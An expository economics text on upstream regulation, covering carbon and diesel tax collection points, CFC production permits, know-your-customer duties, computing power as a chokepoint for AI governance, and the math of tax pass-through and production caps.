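# Regulating a few suppliers to control what many small users do

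## Why regulators place controls on a few suppliers

Upstream regulation places rules on a few firms to change what their many customers do. Governments use it for motor fuel, industrial chemicals, the ingredients of illegal drugs and payment services. In recent years the United States has also used it for the processors that companies use to build artificial intelligence. These markets have thousands or millions of users, most of whom do nothing wrong. Inspecting each of them would be expensive and would bring officials into homes, workshops and private computers.

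A government that wants to charge for the carbon dioxide from driving could meter every vehicle's exhaust or bill every refinery. *The Design of a Carbon Tax* (Metcalf and Weisbach, 2009) gives figures of about 146 petroleum refineries and 247 million registered motor vehicles in the United States. The number of refineries has changed little since then. *Driving Progress* (2026), the annual report of the refiners' trade association, AFPM, gives 130 operable refineries.

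Regulators describe such markets as a chain that runs from the making of an input to its final use. Stages nearer the making of the input are upstream, and those nearer its use are downstream. Columbia's Center on Global Energy Policy uses these terms for carbon taxes, which can be imposed at several points between the production of fuel and its consumption. A chokepoint is a stage where a few firms handle most of an input that many others need.

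The chokepoint can lie partway along the supply chain. The United States had almost 450,000 natural gas wells in 2007, far too many to tax conveniently. But the 500 largest operators accounted for more than 93% of production, and virtually all gas passes through the pipeline system. For coal, taxing upstream hardly reduces the number of taxpayers, since Metcalf and Weisbach found 1,438 mines and 1,470 coal-fired generating units. They still preferred to tax the mines, partly because mines also release methane, which the same taxpayer could then account for. They advised looking along the whole chain for the place where it is easiest to tax all or almost all of a fuel.

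Adding up the three fossil fuels, they estimated that a tax collected at fewer than 3,000 points could cover 80% of US greenhouse gas emissions. This is possible partly because a given unit of fuel emits the same amount of carbon wherever and whenever someone burns it, so the quantity of fuel sold is an almost perfect measure of the carbon emitted. The main exception is fuel that nobody burns. For example, some of what leaves a refinery ends up in asphalt, and a tax at the refinery gate would also apply to it unless the government refunded the tax through a credit.

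Controlling a few suppliers can save a lot in administration. In the 1980s the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to cut the supply of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-damaging chemicals used in refrigerators, car air conditioners, aerosol cans and the making of many other goods. Only five domestic firms made them. The agency had considered approving a technical plan for each factory that made or used CFCs, which it estimated would cost industry $227 million at the start and $122 million in each later year. It estimated that tradable permits or fees would cost industry between $1.0 million and $1.9 million at the start and between $1.0 million and $23.6 million a year afterwards. Both sets of estimates appear in the Federal Trade Commission's *Comments of the Staff of the Bureau of Economics* (1988), which supported the permit system. The difference overstates the savings from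 moving controls to suppliers, because the permit and fee options also replaced detailed engineering plans with reports of how much firms produce. The estimates are also forecasts of paperwork and compliance costs, made before the program began, and they leave out what users would pay for scarcer chemicals.

### Three kinds of control

An upstream rule can be a tax, a limit on quantity or a duty to screen customers. Each requires something different of the supplier, and end users notice each one differently.

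Under a tax, the supplier is the remitter, meaning that it measures what it sells, multiplies by a rate and sends the money to the government. It need not bear the cost itself, since it will usually raise its price by some share of the tax (the pass-through rate). Users who can easily do without the input then buy less of it, and users who value it above the new price carry on as before. The supplier does not have to know anything about them. However, a harmless buyer and a dangerous one pay the same amount per unit, and the dangerous one may be more willing to pay it.

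Under a quantity limit, a supplier must stay below a ceiling. The current US rules for hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), a later family of ozone-depleting chemicals, are an example. The EPA gives producers and importers allowances based on their past activity, and a company uses one allowance for each kilogram it makes or imports. Companies may trade allowances, and a company that exports HCFCs it made or imported can request back the allowances it used for them. Users again face higher prices, this time because supply is smaller, or waiting lists if suppliers ration their stock instead of raising prices.

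With a tax, the government sets the charge and finds out afterwards how much people buy, while with a ceiling it sets the quantity and the price adjusts. Tax revenue goes to the treasury, but if the government gives away the allowances under a ceiling, suppliers can sell less at a higher price and keep the extra money. Staff at the Federal Trade Commission called this a windfall and urged the EPA to auction the CFC permits.

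A duty to screen is harder to meet because the supplier must judge the buyer. The supplier usually does this through a know-your-customer check, which establishes who the customer is, who owns it and what it will do with the product. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a check for firms that rent out computing power, covering the customer's identity, ultimate owners, key personnel and stated purpose. Most users fill in a form and perhaps wait, while a few are refused. The price hardly changes, apart from the cost of the checks.

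Lawyers dealt with the third kind of control before they dealt with AI or ozone. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should impose liability on parties who neither commit misconduct nor chiefly profit from it but might be able to prevent it. His examples include accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud, and employers who hire people without the right to work. A chemical distributor or a bank that must vet its customers is in a similar position. It can see things the state cannot, such as an odd order or a customer with no plausible use for the goods, but it loses business whenever it turns a customer away.

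### How much of the activity a control reaches

A rule that covers only a few suppliers is cheap to administer, but it may not change much of the risky activity. The rule's reach is the share of that activity it changes, which depends on three other shares.

The first is the share of the input's supply that passes through the regulated firms. Imports, small producers, old stock and theft all lower it. The second is the share of the risky activity that needs the input at all, since some people will have another way of doing the same thing. The third is the share of the remaining risky use that the control can tell apart from lawful use and stop. Multiplying them gives a rough estimate:

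**Reach = share of supply covered × share of risky activity that needs the input × share of risky use identified and stopped**

This formula is an aid for comparing cases and does not come from the research literature. If the regulated firms handle 90% of the supply, 80% of the risky activity needs the input, and the control identifies and stops 70% of the risky use subject to it, then reach is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.50. The control would leave about half of the risky activity untouched, even though each of the three shares is fairly high.

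Of every 100 risky acts in the example, 20 do not need the input and another 8 use input from suppliers outside the rule. These 28 acts are leakage, meaning risky activity that continues through suppliers, places or substitutes the control does not cover. The other 72 pass through regulated firms, where the control stops about 50 and misses about 22. Better screening might catch more of those 22, but it would not reduce the leakage. To do that, the government would have to extend the control to more suppliers, countries or substitutes.

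In climate policy, leakage has a narrower meaning, which is that production shifts to countries that put no price on carbon. Metcalf and Weisbach proposed border taxes to limit it but admitted that there was no simple and clearly legal way to impose them, because customs officers would need to know how a foreign factory made each product and what energy it used. The broader sense of leakage also includes smuggling, home production and switching to a different chemical.

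The multiplication assumes that the three shares are independent, which they often are not. Firms that handle 90% of all sales may handle a much smaller share of sales to people with something to hide, because those people expect a refusal and shop elsewhere. If the regulated firms supply only half of what risky users buy, the same example gives 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.28. The shares also change over time. A control that raises the price of an input gives users a reason to find a substitute and outsiders a reason to start making the input, so an estimate from the first year of a rule may well be too high for the fifth.

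Fewer than 3,000 carbon taxpayers would account for 80% of US emissions, but this figure measures coverage and does not mean that emissions would fall by 80%. It comes from the first two shares, because nearly all fossil fuel passes the proposed collection points and burning it produces about 80% of US emissions. The third share depends on how strongly people respond to the price. A carbon tax regulator does not need to separate harmful combustion from harmless, since every ton counts as harm. With drug precursors or AI, separating harmful uses from lawful ones is most of the regulator's work. A total ban on the input would make this unnecessary, but it would also stop the lawful users, and reach does not measure that loss.

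### Computing power as a candidate chokepoint

The AI model behind a chatbot is a neural network, a mathematical structure whose behavior depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. To train the model, computers repeatedly pass huge amounts of text or images through the network, measure how far its output is from the desired one, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. Anyone who has the weights can then run the finished model, a process engineers call inference. The computer takes in a question and uses the weights, without changing them, to work out an answer, typically one word or piece of a word at a time.

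Both steps consist almost entirely of arithmetic. One arithmetic operation is called a FLOP (short for floating-point operation), and the total number of FLOP measures the computing power, or compute, used in a training run. The European Union's AI Act places additional duties on general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a one followed by 25 zeros. The largest runs probably passed 10²⁶ in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary of an international scientific assessment. A machine doing 10²⁰ operations a second nonstop would take nearly twelve days to do 10²⁶.

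Developers get this kind of speed by linking thousands of AI chips, which are high-end processors built for AI work in data centers, not the chips in phones and home computers. Some developers own their chips, but most rent time on them from cloud companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google. A supplier in this market may therefore sell chips or rent out time on them.

The fullest case for using compute as a point of control comes from Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a group drawn from OpenAI, policy institutes and several universities. They began from the same difficulty as the carbon tax designers. Regulating every use of every model is in their view neither feasible nor desirable, because copies spread easily and a single copy runs on fairly little hardware. Of the things that go into a model, data and algorithms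 are also easy to copy. Compute is physical, and they attributed four properties to it:

- It is detectable. A cluster of 20,000 leading chips draws more than 25 megawatts, and the buildings that house such clusters can cover the area of several football fields.
- It is excludable. Whoever possesses a chip can stop others from using it, and two users cannot have the same computing time.
- It is quantifiable. Officials can count chips, and each chip has a known speed and memory.
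- A concentrated industry makes it, with one or a few firms dominating several steps of the chip supply chain.

Each property has limits. A satellite image may reveal a data center but not what its computers are doing, and most large data centers do a great deal of work unrelated to AI. Chips are also easier to count than the compute used to make a particular model. As *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) points out, a developer could claim that it spread its compute across several models, or that much of it was wasted and didn't contribute to the final model. Ansari found that the compute rules in the European Union and the United States relied on companies' self-reported figures, with no independent technical way to check them. The industry's present concentration may also fade, and Ansari warns that the period in which it makes hardware controls practical is getting shorter.

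Concentration increases the share of supply that passes through regulated firms. The reach of controls also depends on how much the regulated activity relies on that supply. The most capable general-purpose AI models depend heavily on compute, since their developers have used ever more of it to improve them. Some specialized systems depend on it less, and Sastry and colleagues accept that small AI systems with, for example, military uses would require other kinds of rule.

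A chip supplier may struggle to tell harmful uses from harmless ones, because a chip performs the same multiplications for a hospital as for a criminal. The supplier has to infer the purpose from the customer or the pattern of use. Ansari reports that automatic classifiers have distinguished AI training from other computing jobs with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but in settings where the customer had no reason to hide. Nobody has systematically tested them on customers who disguise their work. Even a perfect classifier would show only that someone is training a model, and most people who train models are doing nothing that a regulator wants to stop.

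## Who bears a tax placed on suppliers

A supplier that pays a tax to the government usually recovers part of it by raising its price, so its customers share the cost. Economists call this division the incidence of the tax.

How buyers and sellers share the cost of the tax depends on how readily each responds to a change in price. Elasticity measures this response as the percentage change in the quantity bought or sold when the price changes by 1%. If buyers have an elasticity of 0.5, a 1% rise in price leads them to buy 0.5% less. (Strictly the number is −0.5, but economists often drop the minus sign.) Sellers' elasticity measures how much more they offer when they receive a higher price.

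### Many competing suppliers

In a competitive market there are so many sellers that none can influence the price. Suppose buyers pay a price p and the government takes a tax t on each unit, so sellers keep p − t. The market is in balance when the quantity that buyers want at p equals the quantity that sellers offer at p − t:

D(p) = S(p − t)

Now let the government introduce a small tax. The buyer's price rises by a fraction of it, the pass-through rate ρ, and what the seller keeps falls by the remaining fraction, 1 − ρ. Buyers cut their purchases in proportion to ρ times the demand elasticity. Sellers cut their output in proportion to (1 − ρ) times the supply elasticity. These cuts must be equal, since every unit sold is also a unit bought. Setting them equal and solving for ρ gives:

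**Pass-through rate = supply elasticity ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)**

With a supply elasticity of 2 and a demand elasticity of 0.5, the pass-through rate is 2 ÷ (2 + 0.5), or 0.8. A $10 tax raises the buyer's price by $8, and sellers keep $2 less. If the price was $100 before the tax, buyers face an 8% increase and buy about 4% less. Sellers receive 2% less and offer about 4% less, so the market balances.

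The side that responds less to price bears more of the tax. If we swap the elasticities, so that supply's is 0.5 and demand's is 2, the pass-through rate drops to 0.2 and the buyer's price rises by only $2, a quarter as much as before. But these buyers are four times as sensitive to price, so the 2% increase again makes them buy about 4% less.

Elasticities also change with time. An existing factory will often keep running at a somewhat lower price, because its owners have already spent the money to build it. Its supply elasticity is close to zero, so a tax comes mostly out of its profits and doesn't reduce use much. Over several years, the owners can decide not to replace worn-out machinery or build the next plant. Supply becomes more elastic, so buyers bear more of the tax and the quantity falls further.

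### Suppliers with market power

Chokepoints rarely look like this, because they have few firms and each can influence the price. The extreme case is a monopolist, the only seller in its market.

A monopolist produces up to the point where the revenue from one more unit, its marginal revenue, equals the cost of making that unit. Marginal revenue is lower than the price, because the firm has to lower its price on everything it sells in order to sell one more. Suppose each unit costs the same to make. A tax adds t to that cost, so the monopolist reduces its output until marginal revenue has also risen by t. As output falls, the price moves up along the demand curve. How far it moves depends on how steep the two curves are:

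**Pass-through rate = slope of the demand curve ÷ slope of the marginal revenue curve**

If demand is a straight line, such as P = 100 − q, total revenue is 100q − q² and marginal revenue is 100 − 2q. The marginal revenue curve is twice as steep as the demand curve, so the pass-through rate is one half. A monopolist with a unit cost of $20 would sell 40 units at $60 each. After a tax of $10 per unit, it would sell 35 at $65.

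Pass-through can also exceed one. If demand has the same elasticity at every price, the monopolist's best price is a fixed multiple of its cost. The multiple is 2 when the elasticity is 2, and 1.5 when it is 3. A $10 tax therefore raises the price by $20 or $15, because the firm marks up the tax by the same percentage as its other costs. If demand is a straight line instead, buyers become more sensitive to price as it rises, and the monopolist gives up some of its markup to keep them.

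A monopolist loses from a tax even if it raises its price by more than the tax. Weyl and Fabinger showed in *Pass-through as an Economic Tool* (2012; published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2013) that a monopolist bears all of a small tax, and that its customers bear an additional share equal to the pass-through rate. The monopolist had already chosen its most profitable price, so changing that price slightly barely affects its profit and cannot recover the tax. In the straight-line example, the monopolist's profit falls by $375, from $1,600 to $1,225. Consumer surplus, the difference between what the goods are worth to buyers and what they pay, falls by $187.50. Together, the monopolist and its customers lose $562.50, much more than the $350 the government collects, because the monopolist was already selling too little and now sells even less.

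Most concentrated markets lie between competition and monopoly. Weyl and Fabinger described the cases in between with a conduct parameter θ, which they defined as the markup (as a share of the price) multiplied by the elasticity of demand. It is 0 under perfect competition and 1 under monopoly. When the firms are alike, the division of a small tax is:

**Buyers' loss ÷ sellers' loss = ρ ÷ (1 − (1 − θ)ρ)**

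In a textbook case, four identical firms each choose how much to produce, with straight-line demand and a constant unit cost. Here θ is one quarter and the pass-through rate is 0.8, so for each dollar of tax revenue, buyers lose 80 cents and the firms lose 40 cents. With only one firm, buyers would lose 50 cents and the firm would lose the full dollar, so having more competitors shifts the burden of the tax toward buyers.

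The formula assumes that the firms are equally strong. When they are not, Weyl and Fabinger found that a tax reduces profits more if it falls on the firms with the most market power. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2021), in *Pass-Through as an Economic Tool*, later corrected their formulas for the effect of outside supply entering a market, which is a separate question from how a tax is shared.

### A chain of two monopolists

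An input often passes through more than one firm with market power before it reaches a user. Suppose a single manufacturer makes a good for $20 and sells it to a single retailer, whose customers have the demand curve P = 100 − q.

The retailer treats the wholesale price w as its cost and sells the quantity at which its marginal revenue, 100 − 2q, equals w. The manufacturer knows this, so it treats w = 100 − 2q as its demand curve, which makes its own marginal revenue 100 − 4q. It sets that equal to its cost of $20, which gives a quantity of 20, a wholesale price of $60 and a retail price of $80.

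A $10 tax on the manufacturer raises its cost to $30. The quantity falls to 17.5, the wholesale price rises to $65 and the retail price rises to $82.50. The manufacturer passes on half of the tax and the retailer passes on half of that, so a quarter of it reaches the customer. If both stages were competitive, the price would equal the cost and rise by the full $10, from $20 to $30.

| Market | Retail price before and after the tax | Quantity before and after | Fall in quantity |
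|---|---|---|---|
| Competition at both stages | $20, then $30 | 80, then 70 | 12.5% |
| One monopolist selling directly | $60, then $65 | 40, then 35 | 12.5% |
| Two monopolists in a chain | $80, then $82.50 | 20, then 17.5 | 12.5% |

The price increases range from $2.50 to $10, but the quantity falls by an eighth each time. At $20 customers are not very sensitive to price, with an elasticity of 0.25, so it takes a 50% increase to reduce their purchases by an eighth. At $80 they are already close to giving the product up, with an elasticity of 4, so an increase of about 3% is enough. A retail price rise of only 3% therefore does not mean that the tax has failed.

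The drop in units is much smaller in the chain, 2.5 against 10, because the two markups had already removed three quarters of the use. A tax therefore prevents fewer risky acts in a market where high prices have already discouraged most users.

The size of the price rise also depends heavily on the shape of demand, which is hard to observe. Suppose the same two monopolists faced customers with a constant elasticity of 2. Each firm would charge double its cost, so the retail price would start at $80 as before. The $10 tax would then raise the price to $120 and reduce the quantity sold by 56%. Someone who knew only that the product cost $20 to make and sold for $80 could not tell whether a $10 tax would add $2.50 or $40 to the price.

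In the chain with straight-line demand, the manufacturer loses $187.50, the retailer loses $93.75 and the customers lose about $47. These losses do not depend on which firm pays the tax. If the retailer had to send in the $10 instead of the manufacturer, the wholesale price would fall to $55, the retail price would still rise to $82.50, and each party would lose the same amount.

### Whether it matters who sends in the money

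This result holds in competitive markets generally, because the balance between demand and supply depends only on what the buyer pays and what the seller keeps. If a $10 tax raises the buyer's price from $100 to $108, the seller can collect $108 and send $10 to the government, or the buyer can pay the seller $98 and send the government $10. Weyl and Fabinger trace the idea to the engineer Fleeming Jenkin in the early 1870s and show that it also holds for a monopolist.

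If it is right, a government can decide who should bear a tax separately from who should collect it, and can collect it wherever that is cheapest. Metcalf and Weisbach relied on this when they proposed to collect a US carbon tax at fewer than 3,000 points. The mines, gas operators and refineries in their plan add up to 2,084 taxpayers, so importers could be added while staying below 3,000. Natural gas, for example, could enter or leave the country at only 55 places. Many of the firms were also used to paying. Gas operators already paid state taxes on what they extracted, so the states were collecting the necessary data.

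They thought the tax could reach almost 90% of emissions at modest extra cost. Cement making releases carbon dioxide from limestone as well as from fuel, and 39 companies owned all 116 US cement plants. There were 23 steel mills and about 1,800 landfills. The remaining emissions are harder to tax. Nitrous oxide from farm soil made up almost 4% of US emissions, but the amount depends on the soil, the fertilizer and how the farmer works the land, and nobody can measure it field by field. Tax Notes' *Treasury OTA Report Says Carbon Tax Would Allow for 'Tax Swap'* describes a similar assessment by the US Treasury's tax analysts, who put fossil fuel combustion at roughly 76% of emissions and thought that taxes at distinct points in the supply chain could cover essentially all of it.

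One objection to collecting a tax so far upstream is that drivers and households will not notice it in the price of fuel. Economists have found that shoppers and toll-road users respond more to charges they can see. Metcalf and Weisbach doubted that this would matter much for carbon. Fuel companies would probably advertise how much of the price was tax, and the largest energy users are power companies and factories, which watch their costs closely.

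A bigger obstacle is that regulators set some prices, including electricity rates in many US states. If a state's public commission refuses to let a power company recover the tax through its rates, households pay the old price, and the tax gives them no reason to use less electricity. The problem is worse with tradable permits that the government hands out free. Using a permit costs a power company the money it could have made by selling it, but a commission is unlikely to let the company charge customers for a permit it got free.

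Collecting the tax upstream also charges careful and careless users alike, unless the government adds a refund. Metcalf and Weisbach give the example of the refrigerant in a car's air conditioner, which warms the climate only if it escapes. Suppose the tax on all of it would be $1,000. The government could collect that amount when someone buys the car, then refund the tax on whatever refrigerant a scrapyard recovers. A handful of manufacturers make the early payment, but the refund still rewards the person who disposes of the car properly.

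### How evasion changes who bears a tax

The idea that it does not matter who remits a tax has been part of introductory economics for generations. In the University of Michigan's *UM Professor Joel Slemrod Published in the American Economic Journal*, the tax economist Joel Slemrod calls it a folk theorem, something people believe without a rigorous proof. The idea fails if some remitters can cheat more easily than others.

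Kopczuk, Marion and colleagues (2013), in *Do the Laws of Tax Incidence Hold?*, a working paper that Slemrod co-wrote, explain why with a model of fuel retailers. A retailer that has to send in the tax can hide some of its sales and keep the tax on them. Each further gallon is harder to hide, because of the work of concealing it and the risk of a penalty. The retailer stops when hiding one more gallon would cost as much as the tax it saves. Until then, cheating is profitable. The profit attracts new retailers, and their competition pushes the price down until the extra profit is gone. If all retailers are alike, anyone can open a station and the wholesale price is fixed, the result is simple:

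**Pass-through rate = 1 − (gallons hidden ÷ gallons sold)**

If every retailer hides a fifth of its sales, a 10-cent tax increase raises the pump price by only 8 cents. Drivers save the other 2 cents, and the treasury loses that revenue. If the government instead collects the tax at a stage of the supply chain where nobody can evade it, the same increase raises the price by the full 10 cents.

Retailers differ in how willing and able they are to cheat, so the price depends on evasion by the firms that are only just profitable enough to stay open. A well-placed station that hides a great deal, but would stay open anyway, keeps the money. A higher tax also draws in firms that are good at evasion, and their lower prices drive out some honest firms with low costs. Firms that evade well therefore have a reason to lobby for the government to collect the tax at their own stage.

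### The evidence from state diesel taxes

Kopczuk and colleagues tested this on US state taxes on diesel. Refineries make the fuel, and large companies known as prime suppliers hold it at bulk terminals. Regional distributors buy it there and deliver it to filling stations and trucking firms. At the time of the study, states taxed diesel at between 8 and 35.1 cents a gallon. Over the years, different states had collected the tax from the terminals, the distributors or the stations.

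Each collection point allows a different kind of cheating. Heating oil is chemically the same as diesel, apart from limits on sulfur, but carries no road tax, so a terminal or distributor can falsely claim that taxable fuel will be used for heating. When the federal government began requiring red dye in untaxed fuel in October 1993, reported sales of road diesel rose 25% to 30%, which suggests that such claims had been common. Distributors could also sell fuel through a series of dummy companies, and the one that owed the tax would disappear. Or they could report shipping fuel across a state line when they had not. Collecting at filling stations makes false claims about use or destination harder, since nearly everything a station sells goes into vehicles in that state. But there are a great many stations and only 1,343 active bulk terminals, so inspectors can watch the terminals much more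 closely. It was not obvious in advance which advantage would be larger.

The researchers used annual Federal Highway Administration surveys to record where each state collected the tax from 1986 to 2006. In 1986, 37 states collected it from distributors and the rest from retailers. By the end of 2006, 20 states collected it from prime suppliers, and only New Jersey and Oregon still collected it from retailers. Of the 29 changes during this period, 28 moved collection upstream. Nesvisky (2013), in *Point of Collection and the Pass-Through of Excise Taxes*, attributes this partly to the cost of monitoring many small remitters.

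They combined these records with monthly state diesel prices from the Energy Information Administration, giving 5,435 observations. They then compared how much the pump price changes with the tax under each collection rule, controlling for lasting differences between states and for anything that affects all states in the same month, such as the price of crude oil. They also adjusted for unemployment, taxes in neighboring states and the demand for heating oil in cold weather.

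Across all states, drivers paid about 91% of a tax increase. The figure varied with the point of collection:

| Who sends in the tax | Estimated rise in pump price for a 10-cent tax increase | Change in taxed gallons after a move away from retail collection |
|---|---|---|
| Filling stations | 8.8 cents | (starting point) |
| Distributors | 9.8 cents | up about 6.7% |
| Prime suppliers at terminals | 10.9 cents | up about 8.2% |

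The estimate for terminals is above 10 cents, but by less than the margin of error. The difference between terminals and filling stations is statistically significant. The evidence for a difference between distributors and filling stations is weaker, since a gap that large would appear about 7% of the time even if there were no true difference.

The main evidence that evasion is responsible comes from a separate set of annual records of how much fuel each state taxed. When a state stopped collecting the tax from filling stations, the reported quantity rose at once. The increase probably came from sales that had been hidden, not from people burning more diesel, since the same change tended to raise the price.

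Wholesale prices fit this explanation too. A 10-cent tax increase raised the pre-tax wholesale price by 2.4 cents more where terminals sent in the tax than where stations did. Wholesale prices accounted for almost all of the difference at the pump, so any other explanation would also have to work through the wholesale price.

The evidence is weaker on moving collection from distributors to terminals. Pass-through rose by about 23 cents on the dollar in states that did this, but the estimate is much less certain once the analysis allows for a gradual trend in pass-through. The number of taxed gallons did not change detectably, although revenue should have risen if the move had stopped a lot of cheating by distributors. Most of the reduction in cheating seems to have come from moving collection away from filling stations.

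Another check used only states that moved collection from stations to distributors, comparing prices before and after the change. Pass-through rose from 68% to about 136%. The direction supports the main finding, but the size is hard to believe, because nothing in the model explains why drivers would pay so much more than the tax. The estimate comes from 751 observations in a small group of states.

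States also chose when to change their rules, possibly for reasons that affected prices. Kopczuk and colleagues looked for such reasons and found few differences between states that changed their rules and states that did not. The result held after they adjusted for how concentrated the wholesale market was. The price data cover only some states, mainly colder ones that use a lot of heating oil. The margins of error may also be too narrow. The researchers calculated them by treating observations from the same month as related, but a state's own observations are related as well, because it keeps the same collection rule for years. The peer-reviewed version, *Does Tax-Collection Invariance Hold?* (Kopczuk, Marion and colleagues, 2016), kept both main conclusions, that collecting upstream raises pass-through and that it raises revenue.

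Both changes are welcome to a government that wants to reduce fuel use, because a higher price discourages driving and more of the tax reaches the treasury. But drivers pay more even if the tax rate stays the same, so moving the point of collection is partly a tax increase on people who had unknowingly benefited from someone else's fraud.

### When cheating is not the reason

Washington State's cannabis market offers a test in which taxes are hard to evade, because the state tracks every plant from cultivation to sale and audits firms often. Until July 2015, the state charged a 25% tax on each sale between firms and on each retail sale. It then replaced these with a single 37% tax on retail sales, which was meant to keep revenue about the same.

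Hansen, Miller and Weber (2017), in *Getting into the Weeds of Tax Invariance*, compared prices in the week of the reform with prices in the weeks around it. If it did not matter who remitted the tax, manufacturers should have cut their prices by at least 17.7%, passing on the tax they no longer owed. They cut prices by 7.2% and kept about two thirds of the savings. Consumer prices, including tax, rose by 2.5% when they should have stayed the same or fallen.

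Moving a tax from manufacturers to retailers is less neutral than usual when the tax is a percentage rather than a fixed sum and retailers have market power. A percentage tax on retail sales applies to the shop's markup as well as the manufacturer's price, so the move changes what the government is taxing. Hansen and colleagues included this in their model and still found that manufacturers would pass on everything they saved, which real manufacturers did not do.

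The study covers a single reform, and firms had almost no time to prepare. The legislature passed it on June 27, the governor signed it on June 30, and it took effect on July 1. Prices measured so soon afterwards may miss later adjustments, although prices in this market changed often. Still, the study shows that moving a tax along a supply chain can shift money between firms even when nobody is cheating. Suppliers with market power may keep a tax cut that lawmakers intended for their customers.

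### The 2025 US tariffs

A tariff is a tax on imported goods that the importer pays to the government, but foreign suppliers can bear some of the cost by lowering their prices. The United States raised its tariffs sharply in 2025, on goods from 176 countries. NBER's *The Pass-Through of US Tariffs* (2026) summarizes work by Gita Gopinath and Brent Neiman, who used customs data on 19,000 categories of product. They found that for each dollar of tariff, the price of imports including the tariff rose by 94 cents. For the tariffs of 2018 and 2019, the figure was 80 cents.

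In a competitive market, a pass-through rate of 0.94 would mean that foreign supply was about sixteen times as elastic as American demand. That is plausible if exporters can sell to other countries instead. The estimate concerns the price that American importers pay, so it does not show how much of the cost they passed on to shops, factories and consumers.

In September 2025 the average official tariff rate was 27.4%, but importers paid an average of 14.1%. Some goods were exempt because they were already at sea when the tariffs began. The government also exempted particular products and companies, some importers evaded the tariffs, and enforcement was uneven. Many importers began claiming an existing exemption under the trade agreement with Canada and Mexico. They claimed it for less than half of eligible trade in 2024 and for nearly 90% by September 2025. An analyst who compared the price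 rise with the official rate would therefore have estimated pass-through at only about half, and might have concluded that foreign suppliers bore a cost that nobody had paid.

Tariffs on inputs also raised costs for American manufacturers. Gopinath and Neiman estimated how large a tax on all production costs would have had the same effect. In 2025 that tax would have been about one percentage point for manufacturing as a whole and 3.9 points for heavy trucks, which need imported steel and parts. Among the industries where it exceeded two points, 86% raised their prices faster than their usual trend. The researchers regard this as suggestive evidence that manufacturers passed the cost on to their buyers.

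Buyers also changed where they bought. China supplied 22% of US goods imports at the end of 2017, 12% by late 2024 and 8% by September 2025, while India's and Vietnam's shares rose. Some of this shift may reflect production that moved out of China, and some may reflect Chinese goods that reached the United States through another country. NBER describes the split between the two as an open question.

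## Production limits and supply cuts: two historical cases

A cap on production also reaches users through the price, even though it places no duty on them.

### How a cap reaches users

Suppose many competing firms can make a chemical for $20 a unit, and their customers have the demand curve P = 100 − q. Competition keeps the price at $20, so customers buy 80 units. The government then caps production at 40 units. Customers would still want 80 units at $20, so they bid the price up to $60, where they want only 40.

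The chemical goes to the customers who will pay most for it, so users give it up in order of how easily they can do without it. A foam maker with a substitute that costs $35 switches as soon as the price passes $35. A refrigerator maker that would have to redesign its product might keep buying until the price reaches $55. A repair shop whose customers own machines that run on nothing else might still buy at $90.

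That order suits a chemical like a CFC, which does the same damage whoever releases it. It suits a drug ingredient much less well, because someone with a cold can take a different medicine, while a drug producer with a profitable trade will pay far more for the ingredient.

For a small cut, the percentage rise in price is roughly the percentage cut in supply divided by the elasticity of demand. If the elasticity is 0.5, a 10% cut raises the price by about 20%. Buyers respond least in the first few months, because they still own equipment that needs the input and have not yet found an alternative. A sudden cut therefore raises the price sharply, and the increase fades as buyers adapt. If a cap tightens on a published schedule, they can adapt in advance.

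### Who collects the scarcity gain

At a price of $60, each unit sells for $40 more than it costs to make. This difference, $1,600 on 40 units, is the scarcity gain. Customers lose $2,400. Of this, $1,600 goes to whoever collects the scarcity gain, and the other $800 is the net value of the uses that have stopped.

The monopolist in the earlier tax example, which had the same costs and customers, also sold 40 units at $60. A cap can therefore hand competing firms a profit that they could otherwise earn only by forming a cartel, which is one reason for caution about proposals to cap the production of AI chips. The size of the gain depends on how tight the cap is:

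| Cap on output | Price | Scarcity gain | Customers' loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 units (no effect) | $20 | $0 | $0 |
| 60 units | $40 | $1,200 | $1,400 |
| 40 units | $60 | $1,600 | $2,400 |
| 20 units | $80 | $1,200 | $3,000 |
| 0 units | no sales | $0 | $3,200 |

Producers who keep the gain have a reason to accept the first reductions and to resist the last ones.

Users pay $60 a unit whether the government gives the allowances away, auctions them or uses a tax instead of a cap. If it gives them away, producers keep the $1,600. They charge $60 even though the allowances cost them nothing, because customers will pay it and because a firm could sell an unused allowance for $40. If the government auctions the allowances, firms bid up to $40 for each one and the treasury collects the $1,600. A tax of $40 a unit with no cap would also cut sales to 40 units and bring in $1,600.

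Governments can also put a tax on top of a cap. In the example, a $15 tax would leave the price at $60, since the quantity for sale would not change. It would reduce the value of an allowance from $40 to $25 and move $600 to the treasury. Only a tax above $40 would raise the price. With a $50 tax, the price would be $70, customers would buy 30 units, and firms would leave a quarter of the allowances unused.

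### The phase-out of CFCs

In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to limit chemicals that damage the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's ultraviolet light. They limited how much each country could produce and how much it could consume, and they defined consumption by a simple rule:

**Consumption = production + imports − exports**

Under this rule, a country that makes 100 tonnes of a chemical, imports 20 and exports 30 has consumed 90. Officials can get all three numbers from factories and ports, so they do not need to inspect refrigerators. The rule counts a chemical in the year a firm makes or imports it, even if it stays inside a machine for twenty years. It also relies on honest reporting, because secret production appears in none of the three numbers.

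In the United States, officials had to deal with five producers and several importers. The GAO, which audits federal programs for Congress, noted that homes, businesses and industry all used the chemicals, and that the safety of any replacements would affect millions of users. According to Federal Trade Commission staff, the EPA gave the producers and importers tradable permits in proportion to their 1986 production. Its 1988 rule set separate allowances for production and consumption (EPA 1992). Trading allowed production to move to the cheapest plants without raising the total, but new producers had to buy permits that existing producers had received free.

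The treaty at first required CFC production to fall by half over about a decade. EPA officials estimated that the resulting price rises could add $7.2 billion to producers' profits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA Urges Curbs on Profits From Ozone Treaty*. They also worried that producers would stall to keep earning the extra money, and proposed fees or other rules to recover it. The agency asked for comments on a fee or an auction, although GAO's lawyers had found issues the EPA would have to settle first.

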